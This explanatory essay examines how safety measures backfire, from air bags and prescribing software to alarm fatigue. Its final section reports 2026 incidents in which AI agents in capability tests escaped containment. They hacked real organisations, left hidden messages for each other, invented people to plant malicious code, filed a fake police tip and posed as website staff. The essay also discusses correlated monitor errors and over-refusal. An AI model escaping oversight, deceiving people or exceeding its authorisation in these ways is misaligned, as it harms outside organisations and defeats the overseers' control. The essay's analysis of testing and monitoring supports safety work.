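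Collision-avoidance equipment has a similar record. A mid-air collision over San Diego killed 144 people in 1978, and another over Cerritos, near Los Angeles, killed 82 in 1986. Congress then required the equipment, and airlines had fitted it to their larger aircraft by the end of 1993. No large American airliner was in a fatal mid-air collision from then until January 2025, when one crashed over Washington. That jet had the equipment too, but below about 1,000 feet it gives only traffic warnings, not instructions to climb or descend, because a sudden manoeuvre so near the ground could cause a crash.

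Air bags have the best figures for both deaths caused and deaths prevented. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that frontal air bags had saved 50,457 lives in the country by the end of 2017. It attributed more than 290 deaths between 1990 and 2008 to air bags inflating in low-speed crashes that people would usually have survived. Defective Takata inflators, which could burst and throw out metal fragments, have killed at least 28 more people in the United States. By these figures, air bags saved over 150 lives for each death they are known to have caused.

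Early air bags protected most adults but made the front seat more dangerous for small children, a difference that average obscures. Many of those killed by the air bags were children in the front seat, including babies in rear-facing seats. Most of the adults killed were not wearing seat belts properly or were sitting very close. Regulators could remove much of this harm without losing the benefit. From 1997 they allowed less powerful air bags, and they later required designs that could adjust to a child or small adult. Safety campaigns also told parents to put children in the back.

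### Why a list of accidents cannot give a rate

The deaths at Überlingen led to a long official investigation, but when the same collision-avoidance equipment keeps two airliners apart, there may be only a short incident report or none at all. People who read accident investigations therefore learn about safeguards mostly when they fail. In *With safety and security, more can be less*, Norman writes that many attempts to improve safety weaken systems, and gives four general reasons with examples of each. These help explain how safeguards can cause harm, but we can't use them to estimate how often it happens.

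Suppose a fleet would suffer 30 crashes over ten years without any new equipment. The table compares two invented devices:

| | Device A | Device B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes it prevents | 20 | 0 |
| Crashes it causes | 2 | 2 |
| Total crashes with it | 12 | 32 |
| Investigations that blame it | 2 | 2 |

Investigators blame both devices equally often, although one prevents two-thirds of crashes and the other prevents none. The difference appears only in the total number of crashes, which an analyst has to compare with the number that would have happened without the device.

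The simplest way to estimate how many accidents safety equipment prevents is to compare accidents before and after its introduction, but other changes can distort the result, as they could with ground-proximity warnings. NHTSA had a better comparison for air bags because, for some years, many cars had one only on the driver's side. Researchers could compare deaths among drivers with deaths among the passengers beside them in the same crash, which removed most of the other differences. Counts of deaths caused by air bags come from individual investigations and are probably incomplete, because in a severe crash it can be impossible to tell whether the air bag or the impact killed someone.

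Mid-air collisions are too rare for this method, so engineers simulate many close encounters with and without collision-avoidance equipment. They count separately the collisions the equipment fails to prevent and those it causes between aircraft that would otherwise have missed each other. In an invented example, 1,000 simulated encounters end in a collision without the equipment. With it, 150 of those collisions remain and 30 new ones occur, so the overall risk falls by 82 percent. The accuracy of a real simulation depends on its assumptions about how pilots respond, but it can estimate both how many accidents the equipment prevents and how many it causes.

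Near-miss reports can also help analysts count a safeguard's successes and failures, if they record every time it had to act and every time it acted wrongly. The number of successes is an upper limit on the accidents it prevented, because some of those events would have ended harmlessly without it.

### How a regulator weighs a new safeguard

The NRC has to make this comparison before the benefits are known. Under its backfit rule, 10 CFR 50.109, it must generally show that a new requirement for an already approved plant would substantially increase protection of the public or national security, and that this increase justifies the direct and indirect costs.

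Its analysis has to cover the reduction in accident risk, workers' exposure to radiation, and the costs of installation, upkeep and lost operating time. It must also consider "the potential safety impact of changes in plant or operational complexity". Someone needed to consider that impact for the plates at Fermi 1. The accident they were meant for turned out to be impossible, so even a small chance of a plate coming loose was too high.

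Whether a safeguard is worth its cost can depend on how much risk its complexity adds. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new valve would reduce a plant's chance of core damage by 2 in 100,000 a year, but could itself fail in a way that adds 0.5 in 100,000. The net reduction is 1.5 in 100,000 a year, or about 3 in 10,000 over 20 years. If core damage would cost society $20 billion, the valve is worth about $6 million, so at a price of $4 million it would pass this part of the test. If its own failures instead added 1.5 in 100,000 a year, the valve would be worth only about $2 million and would not pass. A real analysis would also discount future benefits.

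The rule has exceptions. The NRC does not have to justify the cost of a change that a plant needs to comply with existing requirements, or that is necessary for adequate protection of the public. It used the adequate-protection exception for its 2012 order on portable equipment. The NRC also generally treats reporting requirements as outside the backfit rule, so a new duty to report near misses would not have to pass the rule's test.

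The commissioners faced a harder choice over filters for the vents at reactors like those at Fukushima. During an accident, operators may have to release gas to keep the containment from bursting, and a filter would catch much of the radioactive material. NRC staff recommended requiring filters in 2012. They acknowledged that the calculated benefits were lower than the costs, but argued that uncertainty about severe accidents and the value of an extra layer of protection justified the filters. In 2013 the commissioners ordered stronger vents and asked for more work on filtering, and in 2015 they decided not to require filters.

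Critics of the rule have a good argument, because the calculated benefit doesn't count accidents missing from the model, such as the hole in Davis-Besse's reactor lid. But the possibility of unknown accidents can be used to justify almost any new equipment, and the model may also be missing accidents that the equipment would cause.

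## What do people do when a safeguard is added?

Many safeguards depend on how people respond to them, and those responses can cancel some of the protection. They are also harder to predict than mechanical faults. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick more easily than what a doctor will do when a computer refuses her prescription, or how a nurse will react to the two-hundredth false alarm of a shift. Much of the best evidence comes from hospitals, where researchers can give a safeguard to some staff and not others, and compare the results.

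### A prescribing alert that worked too well

Doctors in most large hospitals order drugs on a computer, which can show pop-up warnings about a wrong dose or a dangerous combination. They tend to ignore most of these warnings. A stricter safeguard, called a "hard stop", blocks the order until the doctor takes another step, usually calling the pharmacy.

Strom and Schinnar (2011), in *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects*, describe a randomised trial of a nearly hard stop that their group ran at two Philadelphia hospitals and published in 2010. The alert was meant to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, together with an antibiotic that makes patients on warfarin much more likely to bleed. The researchers assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to either the alert or the usual phone call from a pharmacist. A doctor could get past the alert by phoning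 the pharmacy or by entering that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia.

The alert appeared 194 times, and in 57 percent of cases the doctor did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. In the comparison group, the figure was 13.5 percent of the 148 orders that would have set off the alert. The researchers also checked every month for side effects and found four patients whose treatment had suffered. One waited three days for the antibiotic, one who was critically ill did not get a needed preventive antibiotic, and two received warfarin one and three days late. The university's ethics board had at first doubted whether it was ethical to deny the alert to the comparison group, but it stopped the trial after about six months.

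The four patients' records showed no harm from the delays. The trial didn't establish how many bleeds the alert prevented, so it can't show whether the alert did more good than harm. Only 52 patients' orders set off the alert, so about one in 13 of those patients had a delay. Suppose that the alert kept 20 of them from taking both drugs, and that one in 50 patients who take both bleeds seriously. The alert would then be expected to prevent 0.4 serious bleeds, far too few to detect in a trial of this size. Doctors' compliance declined steadily after the first three months. According to Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, the hospitals went back to having a pharmacist call the doctor.

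### Mistakes that prescribing software makes easier

A computerized prescribing system can also lead doctors into errors that were less likely with paper prescriptions. For *Role of Computerized Physician Order Entry Systems in Facilitating Medication Errors* (2005), Koppel, Metlay and colleagues surveyed 261 trainee doctors at an American teaching hospital, and interviewed and shadowed staff. They found 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

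Some errors came from doctors using the doses on the screen as a guide to prescribing, when the system was only listing the units that the pharmacy stocked. If patients usually needed 20 or 30 milligrams of a drug but the pharmacy stocked it in 10-milligram units, some doctors ordered 10 milligrams. In the previous three months, 73 percent of the trainees had used the display to work out a low dose of a drug they rarely prescribed. Doctors also had to enter a new dose and cancel the old one in separate steps, so a patient could end up on both. They could need 20 screens to see everything one patient was taking.

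Other errors arose because the software did not fit the ward's routine. Approval for an antibiotic generally lapsed after three days. Staff put reminder stickers on the paper charts, but doctors were now ordering on the computer and missed them. As a result, 83 percent of the trainees had seen a patient's antibiotics interrupted. Nurses were supposed to record each dose as they gave it, which meant stopping the round to find a terminal and log on. They told Koppel and colleagues that they recorded up to 60 percent of doses later.

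Defenders of the technology replied that the system dated from the late 1960s and that the hospital had since dropped it (American Medical News, 2005). They could also point to studies in which computerised prescribing cut medication errors by up to 81 percent. Koppel's team had catalogued risks and asked how often doctors encountered some of them, but had not measured whether the system caused more errors than it prevented. These are good reasons not to blame prescribing software in general, but the same kinds of mistake have occurred elsewhere. *Computerized prescriber order entry-related patient safety reports*, an analysis of 2,522 medication errors, found that wrong doses and duplicate orders were common among those involving prescribing software.

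A randomised trial at an Australian children's hospital gives a better idea of the overall balance of benefit and harm. In *Short- and long-term effects of an electronic medication management system on paediatric prescribing errors*, Westbrook, Li and colleagues (2022) had wards switch from paper to electronic prescribing in random order and reviewed 35,260 drug orders. In the first 70 days, the total error rate barely changed, but the rate of potentially harmful errors rose by 62 percent. A year after the switch, the total error rate was 36 percent lower than on paper, and the rate of potentially harmful errors was about the same as on paper. Duplicate prescriptions were still 48 percent more common. The one-year comparison was not randomised, so other improvements at the hospital may have contributed.

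### One supplier, three children's hospitals

In 2002, the Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh introduced a commercial computerised prescribing system over six days. In *Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation of a Commercially Sold Computerized Physician Order Entry System*, Han, Carcillo and colleagues (2005) compared deaths before and after the change among children transferred from other hospitals. After adjusting for other factors, a child's odds of dying were more than three times as high after the change.

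Two other hospitals that bought from the same supplier had different results. Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg found no change in intensive care deaths at the Seattle hospital (*Computerized provider order entry implementation*, 2006). Christopher Longhurst and colleagues found that the death rate fell at Stanford's children's hospital (*Decrease in hospital-wide mortality rate*, 2010).

| | Pittsburgh | Seattle | Stanford |
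|---|---|---|---|
| Patients studied | children transferred from other hospitals | children in intensive care | all inpatients except obstetric ones |
| Time studied after the switch | 5 months | 13 months | 18 months |
| Deaths | rose from 2.80% to 6.57% | no change | fell 20% after adjustment |

The most likely explanation is that Pittsburgh changed much more than its software. Before the change, doctors there could order drugs while a sick child was still on the way. Afterwards, they had to wait until the child had arrived and been registered. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006) pointed out in a letter, *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes Implemented With Computerized Physician Order Entry*, that the hospital also moved drug dispensing to a central pharmacy and that nurses and doctors were further apart while orders were being written. Han and colleagues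 studied only transferred children, who were the most exposed to these delays.

Before switching, Seattle's managers went through Pittsburgh's problems with Pittsburgh's staff. They prepared standard sets of orders that were quick to enter, and kept a way to get emergency drugs without the computer. Stanford learned from both hospitals, and found that urgent orders for drugs, scans and laboratory tests were all completed faster after its switch. In Healthcare Innovation's *CPOE and Patient Safety* (2013), Longhurst speculates that this speed could explain the fall in deaths, since harm from medication errors did not measurably change. He adds that Pittsburgh's extra deaths all came in the first three months.

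Speed alone is a poor explanation for the rise at Pittsburgh. Its hurried introduction is often blamed, but Stanford's was also a "big-bang" switch, according to *Finally some good news about CPOE* in Today's Hospitalist. Season is also a weak explanation, because the rise remained when analysts compared the same five months of the year.

None of the three studies was randomised, and Stanford's result is the least certain. Its margin of error runs from a 40 percent fall to a 0.8 percent fall, and Lucile Packard Children's Hospital Stanford acknowledged that other projects may have helped. Still, all three results, and the four delays in the Philadelphia trial, are consistent with the idea that a prescribing system affects deaths mainly by making treatment faster or slower.

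### Alarms that staff stop hearing

A doctor has to respond to a hard stop, but a nurse can ignore most alarms and may start to do so after hearing too many, a problem known as alarm fatigue. According to figures cited in *Improving the Safety, Effectiveness, and Efficiency of Clinical Alarm Systems*, monitors in intensive care set off an average of 150 to 400 alarms per patient per day, or one every four to ten minutes. Estimates of the share that need no action range from 72 to 99 percent.

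The cause is the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms. Manufacturers make their monitors sensitive because a missed heart attack is worse than a false alarm. That is reasonable for one monitor and one patient. But suppose a nurse has two patients, each with 300 alarms a day, and 95 percent of the alarms need no action. She hears 25 alarms an hour, of which only one or two need action.

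The most often quoted figure for the resulting harm comes from a 2013 alert by the Joint Commission, which had received reports of 98 alarm-related events between January 2009 and June 2012. Of these, 80 ended in death and 13 in permanent loss of function, according to ECRI (2013), a patient-safety organisation. A database at the Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices, recorded 566 alarm-related deaths between January 2005 and June 2010, according to Becker's ASC Review's *Joint Commission issues alert on medical device alarm safety*. But the Joint Commission's *Joint Commission Alert Medical Device Alarm Safety in Hospitals* (2013) describes the same database as covering four years.

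Neither number measures alarm fatigue. A death can be alarm-related because a monitor failed or somebody set its limits wrongly. Hospitals report only some alarm-related deaths, and the high proportion of deaths in the Joint Commission's count also reflects the kind of event that hospitals report to it. There is no matching count of patients who survived because an alarm brought a nurse to the bed.

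Better evidence that alarms lose their effect comes from Christopher Bonafide and colleagues (2015), who filmed nurses at a children's hospital. The more unnecessary alarms a nurse had heard in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. Nurses with many alarms may also have been busier, which could explain part of the delay. Other researchers are more doubtful. Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) note in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* that alarm fatigue has no agreed definition, and *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* describes a lack of evidence on how strongly the number of alarms affects it.

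Hospitals can reduce the number of alarms, at least for a while. *Improving the Quality of Nursing Care Through Clinical Alarm Management in Intensive Care Units* (Ferreira, Carrajola and Catalão, 2026) reviewed nine studies published since 2021. In one, adjusting the limits for heart rate and breathing by about 15 percent cut unnecessary alarms by up to 43 percent. In another, alarms increased after the limits were tailored to each patient. Most of the studies were local improvement projects, and few recorded what happened to patients. Ong, Vidanes and colleagues (2026) found much the same in *Reducing Noise and Alarm Burden in Adult Intensive Care Units*, and could not establish whether improvements last.

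The missing patient data matter because wider alarm limits also delay or remove some alarms that a nurse needs to hear. A ward with 43 percent fewer unnecessary alarms is quieter. It is probably also safer if nurses respond faster to the remaining alarms, but these studies have not tested that.

### Leaving it to the other checker

Some trainees in Koppel's study ignored the computer's allergy warnings. The warnings appeared only after a doctor had ordered the drug, and the trainees knew a pharmacist would check the order anyway. Sagan expected this kind of shirking when guards overlap.

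Hospitals rely on the same kind of overlap when they require two nurses to check a high-risk drug before giving it. The check works best if the second nurse calculates the dose without seeing the first nurse's answer. If each nurse misses one error in ten, two independent checks miss one in a hundred. But if half the time the second nurse accepts the first nurse's figure without checking it, the pair misses 5.5 in a hundred.

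Westbrook led another study, published in 2021, in which observers watched nurses give more than 5,000 doses at a children's hospital. Where the rules required a double check, nurses almost always did one, but only about 1 percent of the checks were independent. In over 90 percent, the first nurse had told the second what to expect. Doses with a required double check had no fewer errors than doses with a single check. Errors were less common when nurses chose to double-check a drug that the rules did not require them to, perhaps because they chose the cases that worried them and paid attention.

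In a 2020 review of 13 studies, Alain Koyama and colleagues found too little evidence to conclude that double-checking reduces errors or harm. The strongest evidence for double-checking is a 2018 randomised simulation by Anne Douglass and colleagues. They planted a wrong vial and a dose that was wrong for the patient's weight in a scenario for emergency and intensive-care nurses. Pairs of nurses caught the wrong vial every time, while nurses working alone caught it about half the time. Pairs caught the wrong dose about a third of the time, and single nurses about a tenth of the time.

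These results are compatible. A second nurse can catch some mistakes when she is looking for them, as in the simulation, but the ward study shows that routine checks seldom give her the chance. Even in the simulation, two out of three pairs missed the wrong dose, the mistake that required a calculation.

### Better brakes and faster corners

People can also give up some of a safeguard's protection for something they want more, such as getting home sooner. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that this had happened after the United States introduced car safety standards in the 1960s. He used earlier trends to predict how many people would have died on the roads without the standards, and found that the actual number was about the same. In his account, cars protected their occupants better, but drivers took more risks and killed more pedestrians.

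In the 1980s a Munich taxi company fitted part of its fleet with anti-lock brakes, which let a driver keep steering while braking hard, and left otherwise identical cars without them. Over three years the taxis with anti-lock brakes had slightly more accidents than the others, though the difference could have been due to chance. Observers posing as passengers found that drivers with anti-lock brakes took corners more sharply and kept to their lanes less accurately.

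Critics found serious faults in Peltzman's analysis. Leon Robertson showed in 1977 that it included motorcycles and other vehicles that the standards did not cover. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav ran a better test, using the spread of seat-belt laws across American states. Deaths of car occupants fell as more people wore belts, though by less than the government had claimed, and deaths of pedestrians and cyclists did not rise significantly.

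Even for anti-lock brakes, the Munich results only partly matched later evidence. In 2009 NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, estimated that the brakes had almost no net effect on fatal crashes. Cars with them had more fatal run-off-road crashes but killed about 13 percent fewer pedestrians, the opposite of Peltzman's pattern. The brakes also reduced the overall number of car crashes by 6 percent.

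It makes sense that drivers respond differently to belts and brakes. A driver can feel that better brakes let her corner faster, and a taxi driver earns more by doing so, while a seat belt changes nothing until she crashes. James Hedlund reviewed the research in 2000 and concluded that people compensate mainly when they notice a safeguard and have both a reason and the freedom to change their behavior. Compensation usually reduces a safeguard's benefit but seldom removes all of it.

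### Watching a machine that is usually right

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate a task because people do it unreliably, then ask a person to notice when the machine gets it wrong. People find it hard to concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. They also lose the skill they would need to take over, because they no longer do the task themselves. Both problems get worse as the machine becomes more reliable.

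Experiments have shown that people can follow a machine's suggestions even when they are wrong. In 2023 Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded about 80 percent of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still fell from 82 to 45 percent.

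Evidence about lost skill is newer and weaker. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics began using AI to spot growths in other patients. Doctors found growths in 28 percent of patients before the change and 22 percent after. The study was not randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the drop.

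The strongest contrary evidence comes from a randomised trial of more than 100,000 women in Swedish breast screening. AI marked suspicious areas on the X-rays and sorted them by risk, so that one radiologist read most of them and two read the riskiest. Results published in 2025 showed that this found 29 percent more cancers than the usual reading by two radiologists, with 44 percent less reading. These results include the cases where the AI was right, while Dratsch's experiment measured what happens when it is wrong. Radiologists in the trial may well have relied on the AI too much in some cases, but it still helped them overall.

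### Rules that pile up

The safeguards discussed so far could all do some good. In 2018, Drew Rae and colleagues at Griffith University in Australia described another kind, "safety clutter", meaning procedures, documents and activities that people carry out in the name of safety but that do not make the work itself any safer. Clutter grows when people have to enter the same information on two forms, when they apply a rule written for a dangerous job to harmless ones, or when a procedure is more detailed than anyone needs.

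Safety rules and forms accumulate because they are easier to add than to remove. Adding a form after an accident shows that a manager has responded. If the manager later abolishes it, they get little credit if nothing happens and may be blamed for the next accident, even if the form would not have prevented it. Workers learn to fill in forms without thinking, and may treat the useful ones the same way.

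Hospitals have had some success asking staff what to remove. Hawaii Pacific Health began doing this in 2017 through a programme called "Getting Rid of Stupid Stuff". Nurses nominated a box they had to tick to show that they had visited each patient every hour. Removing it saved about 1,700 hours of nursing time a month across four hospitals, and the nurses still made the visits. The published account reports the time saved but includes no test of whether patient safety changed.

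Such a test is difficult when the harm is rare. Suppose a check halves the rate of serious harm, from 2 in 10,000 doses to 1 in 10,000. A trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 235,000 doses in each group to detect the difference. Without a trial that large, a hospital that drops the check and sees no harm for a year has little evidence about whether the check was preventing harm.

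An easier way to decide which checks to remove is to record what each one catches. If a second signature has stopped no errors in 10,000 doses, or only errors that the pharmacy's computer also flags, it's a good candidate for removal, ideally on a few wards first. But a low count can also mean that nobody is doing the check properly.

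## Have AI safeguards and safety tests caused failures of their own?

A safety test is a safeguard, and it can be dangerous. The high-level switch at Buncefield failed because of a lever added to test it. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a safety test for which the operators had disabled some of the reactor's protection.

Frontier AI developers test whether their models can do dangerous things, such as break into computer networks, to help decide what safeguards a model needs. Many of these tests use agents, models that can operate software and work on a long task alone. A released model normally works behind classifiers, separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Testers often switch the classifiers off to learn what the model could do for someone who got round them. In 2026, agents in several tests acted against real organisations.

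### Five cases from 2026

The most serious case occurred in July, when OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises, to measure its models' abilities and choose safeguards for them. OpenAI (2026) said in its first disclosure that it had left the classifiers off to measure the models' maximum ability. It relied on an isolated environment with no direct internet access, but the agents escaped and looked for the answers elsewhere.

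OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents ran code on dozens of servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took full control of one server, obtained limited private data, and copied some private test data into a public dataset. They also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was unaffected.

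Two AI safety organisations, Redwood Research and METR, investigated the incident. Redwood found that roughly 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been in contact with each other, and that about 700 joined the attack. The investigation concentrated on 7 to 13 July, but there were earlier signs. An agent had left a message for others in May, and late that month an OpenAI team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal service. OpenAI's security staff rebuilt it, which unintentionally erased the messages, and the tests resumed. The people leading that response had not known what the messages meant.

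OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. It reviewed 141,006 runs in which its model Claude could have reached the internet, and found six in which Claude had broken into systems at three organisations, according to Blaze Media's *This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (2026). An outside company, Irregular, hosted the exercises. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says one exercise tested whether a model could help a malicious employee get at sensitive data.

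Tech Trenches' *How Four AI Labs Breached Nine Real Companies* reports that Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the machines were online. One fictional target also shared its name with a real website. In four runs, Claude broke into the real company's systems and reached several hundred rows of its data. In a fifth, Claude published a malicious software package, which 15 real systems downloaded and ran. In the sixth, an unreleased model scanned about 9,000 systems and broke into a company's application, then realised the target was real and stopped.

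Irregular's tests also gave models from OpenAI and Meta unintended internet access. Irregular has not published the total number of incidents. At Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, the weakness was a list of allowed connections that was too permissive, according to EDRM's *Recent AI Evaluation Incidents Expose Gaps in Containment Configuration and Evidence* (2026).

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had its own incident a few days after OpenAI's disclosure. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* reports that AISI ran an evaluation 122 times on seven models to compare a new simulated network with an older one. AISI switched off the classifiers and deliberately gave the agents internet access, as a real attacker would have. Virtual machines separated the agents from AISI's other systems, but the agents could still reach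 other people's systems.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to win over its maintainer. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the activity had started three days earlier. In its technical paper, quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), AISI states that the attempts failed and that it knows of no real-world harm.

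On 9 October, Anthropic disclosed a different set of incidents, many of them on government websites. Claude Haiku 4.5 used an online police form to claim it might have information about a homicide in Philadelphia, according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. Agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department, which never processed them. Later that month, Anthropic added that Claude had bypassed a paywall to obtain total voter counts for the state of Georgia, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic's Claude accessed Georgia state vote count data behind paywall* (2026). Claude had not entered the voter registration system.

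Entrepreneur does not explain what the tests were for. The limits on what agents could do online seem to have been the weak protection, because Anthropic has restricted some internet access during testing. Anthropic says the real-world effects were minimal. The police tip was still a near miss, because a false lead in a murder inquiry could send detectives after an innocent person.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Gemini*, the fifth case began when Trajectory Labs, an AI safety company, tested whether agents using Google's Gemini 4 Argon would break rules when given an impossible task. This was not a hacking test, and the model's built-in safeguards were on. The company told the agents to fetch the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and repeatedly told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the website of Epoch AI, the research organisation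 behind the mathematics benchmark. They sent 36,411 requests in three hours, and some posed as Epoch staff.

Trajectory discovered this in the transcripts and told Epoch the next morning. It then switched to a copy of the website, but on 23 October some agents reached the real one again. Epoch agreed to the experiments that followed. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* reports that nobody's private data was accessed. Trajectory acknowledged that it should have asked permission first and added more protection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google perd le contrôle de ses IA Gemini*. Trajectory suspended its tests on 2 November.

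### What the tests added to the danger

In most of these cases, the protections inside the test were off, missing or too weak. At Fermi 1, by contrast, a loose safety plate started the accident by blocking the coolant. Better isolation or monitoring would have reduced the harm, so these cases don't justify fewer safeguards. But the tests did cause harm themselves. Without ExploitGym, OpenAI's agents would have had no reason to search Hugging Face's servers for the test's answers.

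The design of some tests also encouraged bad behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the ExploitGym exercises, and some of these may have no solution. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the exercises that the agents discussed in their messages during the attack. Trajectory deliberately chose an impossible task. Such a task can show whether an agent will stop when it should, but it also gives the agent a reason to look for answers in places it isn't allowed to access.

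The false instruction in Anthropic's tests also weakened the model's own restraint, which might otherwise have acted as a last safeguard. According to Tech Trenches, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing the malicious package would be wrong if the internet were real, but concluded that it was in a simulation. Blaze Media adds that the model treated the computer's date, in 2026, as evidence that the environment was staged. The instruction does not fully explain the failure, because Claude came across evidence that the system was real and carried on in all four runs against the first company, but reasoned in only two of them that the company must be part of the test.

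Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that people had lumped together different failures, which in his view shared a lack of monitoring. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, called AISI's experiment "good science and reasonable practice". These views are compatible. To measure a model's full ability, a tester may have to turn off the classifiers that would block it, but can leave on a monitor that only watches and raises an alarm. A model that noticed the monitor might behave differently, but knowing when an agent has left the test is worth that small loss of accuracy.

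OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of the monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring for this kind of behaviour.

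Stopping tests after an incident can also delay the discovery of new dangers if the company keeps developing the model in the meantime. Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, and briefly paused its own, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, which would have limited that problem.

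### When one model checks another

A company that runs thousands of agents cannot have people review everything the agents do, so other AI models do most of the monitoring. A monitor is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the agent it monitors.

Elliot Kim, Avi Garg and colleagues measured how often language models make the same errors in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), using more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to share more errors. Larger and more accurate models also had highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

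Shashwat Goel and colleagues found a similar trend in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). More capable models made more similar mistakes, even after adjusting for the overlap that the models' accuracy alone would produce. When models graded answers, they also favoured models that resembled them.

Suppose an agent takes a harmful action once in 1,000 tasks, and a second model monitoring it misses one harmful action in 20. If their errors are independent, a harmful action gets through once in 20,000 tasks. If, for half of the harmful actions, the monitor makes the same mistake as the agent and classifies the action as allowed, a harmful action gets through at least once in 2,000 tasks. The monitor still helps, as extra programs did in Knight and Leveson's experiment, but much less than it would with independent errors.

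It is unclear how far the measured overlap applies to real monitors, because choosing the same wrong answer to an exam question differs from failing to notice a break-in. A monitor also has an easier job, because it can look for suspicious behaviour without doing the agent's task. In a 2025 OpenAI experiment, Bowen Baker and colleagues found that a weaker model could catch a more capable one cheating on programming tasks, especially when it could read the other model's reasoning. That result supports using AI monitors, but it does not justify assuming that two of them would fail independently.

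Models can also talk each other out of a correct judgement, so a second agent may be a poor check on the first. During the Hugging Face attack, one agent held back because it thought the next step would be unauthorised. Another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first took this as permission. Other agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data, but Hugging Face's security team had to end the intrusion.

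### Classifiers that block harmless work

A classifier can block a harmless request, just as a shut-off can trip on a half-full tank. When the model itself declines a harmless request, developers usually call it over-refusal. Early chatbots did this often. In 2023, Paul Röttger and colleagues introduced a test that included safe questions such as how to "kill" a computer program. One version of Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38 percent of the safe questions.

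Later systems are much more precise. In early 2025, Anthropic researchers tested classifiers meant mainly to block help with weapons of mass destruction. The classifiers cut the success rate of a set of synthetic attacks from 86 to 4.4 percent. Refusals of ordinary users' requests rose by 0.38 percentage points, an increase that could have been due to chance, and running the model took about 24 percent more computing power. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that a newer version wrongly refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary requests and needed far less computing power.

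Even that rate can produce many more false alarms than real ones. Suppose a service handles 10 million harmless requests a day and 100 dangerous ones, and its classifier catches 95 of the dangerous ones. It will also block 5,000 harmless requests, so about 98 percent of its blocks will be mistakes. A person reviewing those blocks could easily develop alarm fatigue.

The average also doesn't show which users are blocked most often. A security engineer may be blocked repeatedly, because defending a network involves many of the same questions as attacking one, while someone asking for recipes may never be blocked. OpenAI has a "trusted access" programme that lets approved security teams make fuller use of its models' hacking skills, and it added Hugging Face after the attack. Such exemptions reduce false positives for the people most likely to encounter them, but a stolen account could give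 an attacker the same access.

### Warnings in the October 2026 guidance

On 16 October 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, National Security Agency, and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents act without instructions during training or testing. Several of the practices treat safeguards as things that can fail or do damage.

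A monitor, for example, has to read what an agent writes, so a hostile agent could try to attack it through that text. Under the guidance, operators should assume such attacks are possible and keep agents away from monitoring software and its logs, according to The National Law Review. Operators should also test their monitors by attacking them, but The Vanguard USA notes that they should use AI for such tests only where an agent that exceeds its task could not harm critical systems. The summer's incidents show why this warning is needed, since an AI tester can escape its test like any other agent.

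The guidance also calls for policies on shutting agents down if a monitor fails or someone tampers with it. This is a sensible default for most research, because a needless stop usually wastes only time and computing power. OpenAI has adopted a similar approach to its most severe alerts, expecting staff to pause the activity if they cannot show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The choice would be harder for an agent defending a hospital's network during an attack. Like the valves at Fukushima, that agent might be safer left running when its monitor loses contact.

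The guidance recommends that, after an incident, people verify the key facts and models from outside the agent's family cross-check them. Using a different family follows from the research on shared errors, though Kim and colleagues' results suggest that changing the supplier removes only some of those errors. Investigators are also supposed to preserve the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, as far as they need them. This keeps a dangerous model in existence, so the copies need protection. OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved in the Hugging Face attack and restricted researchers' access to it.

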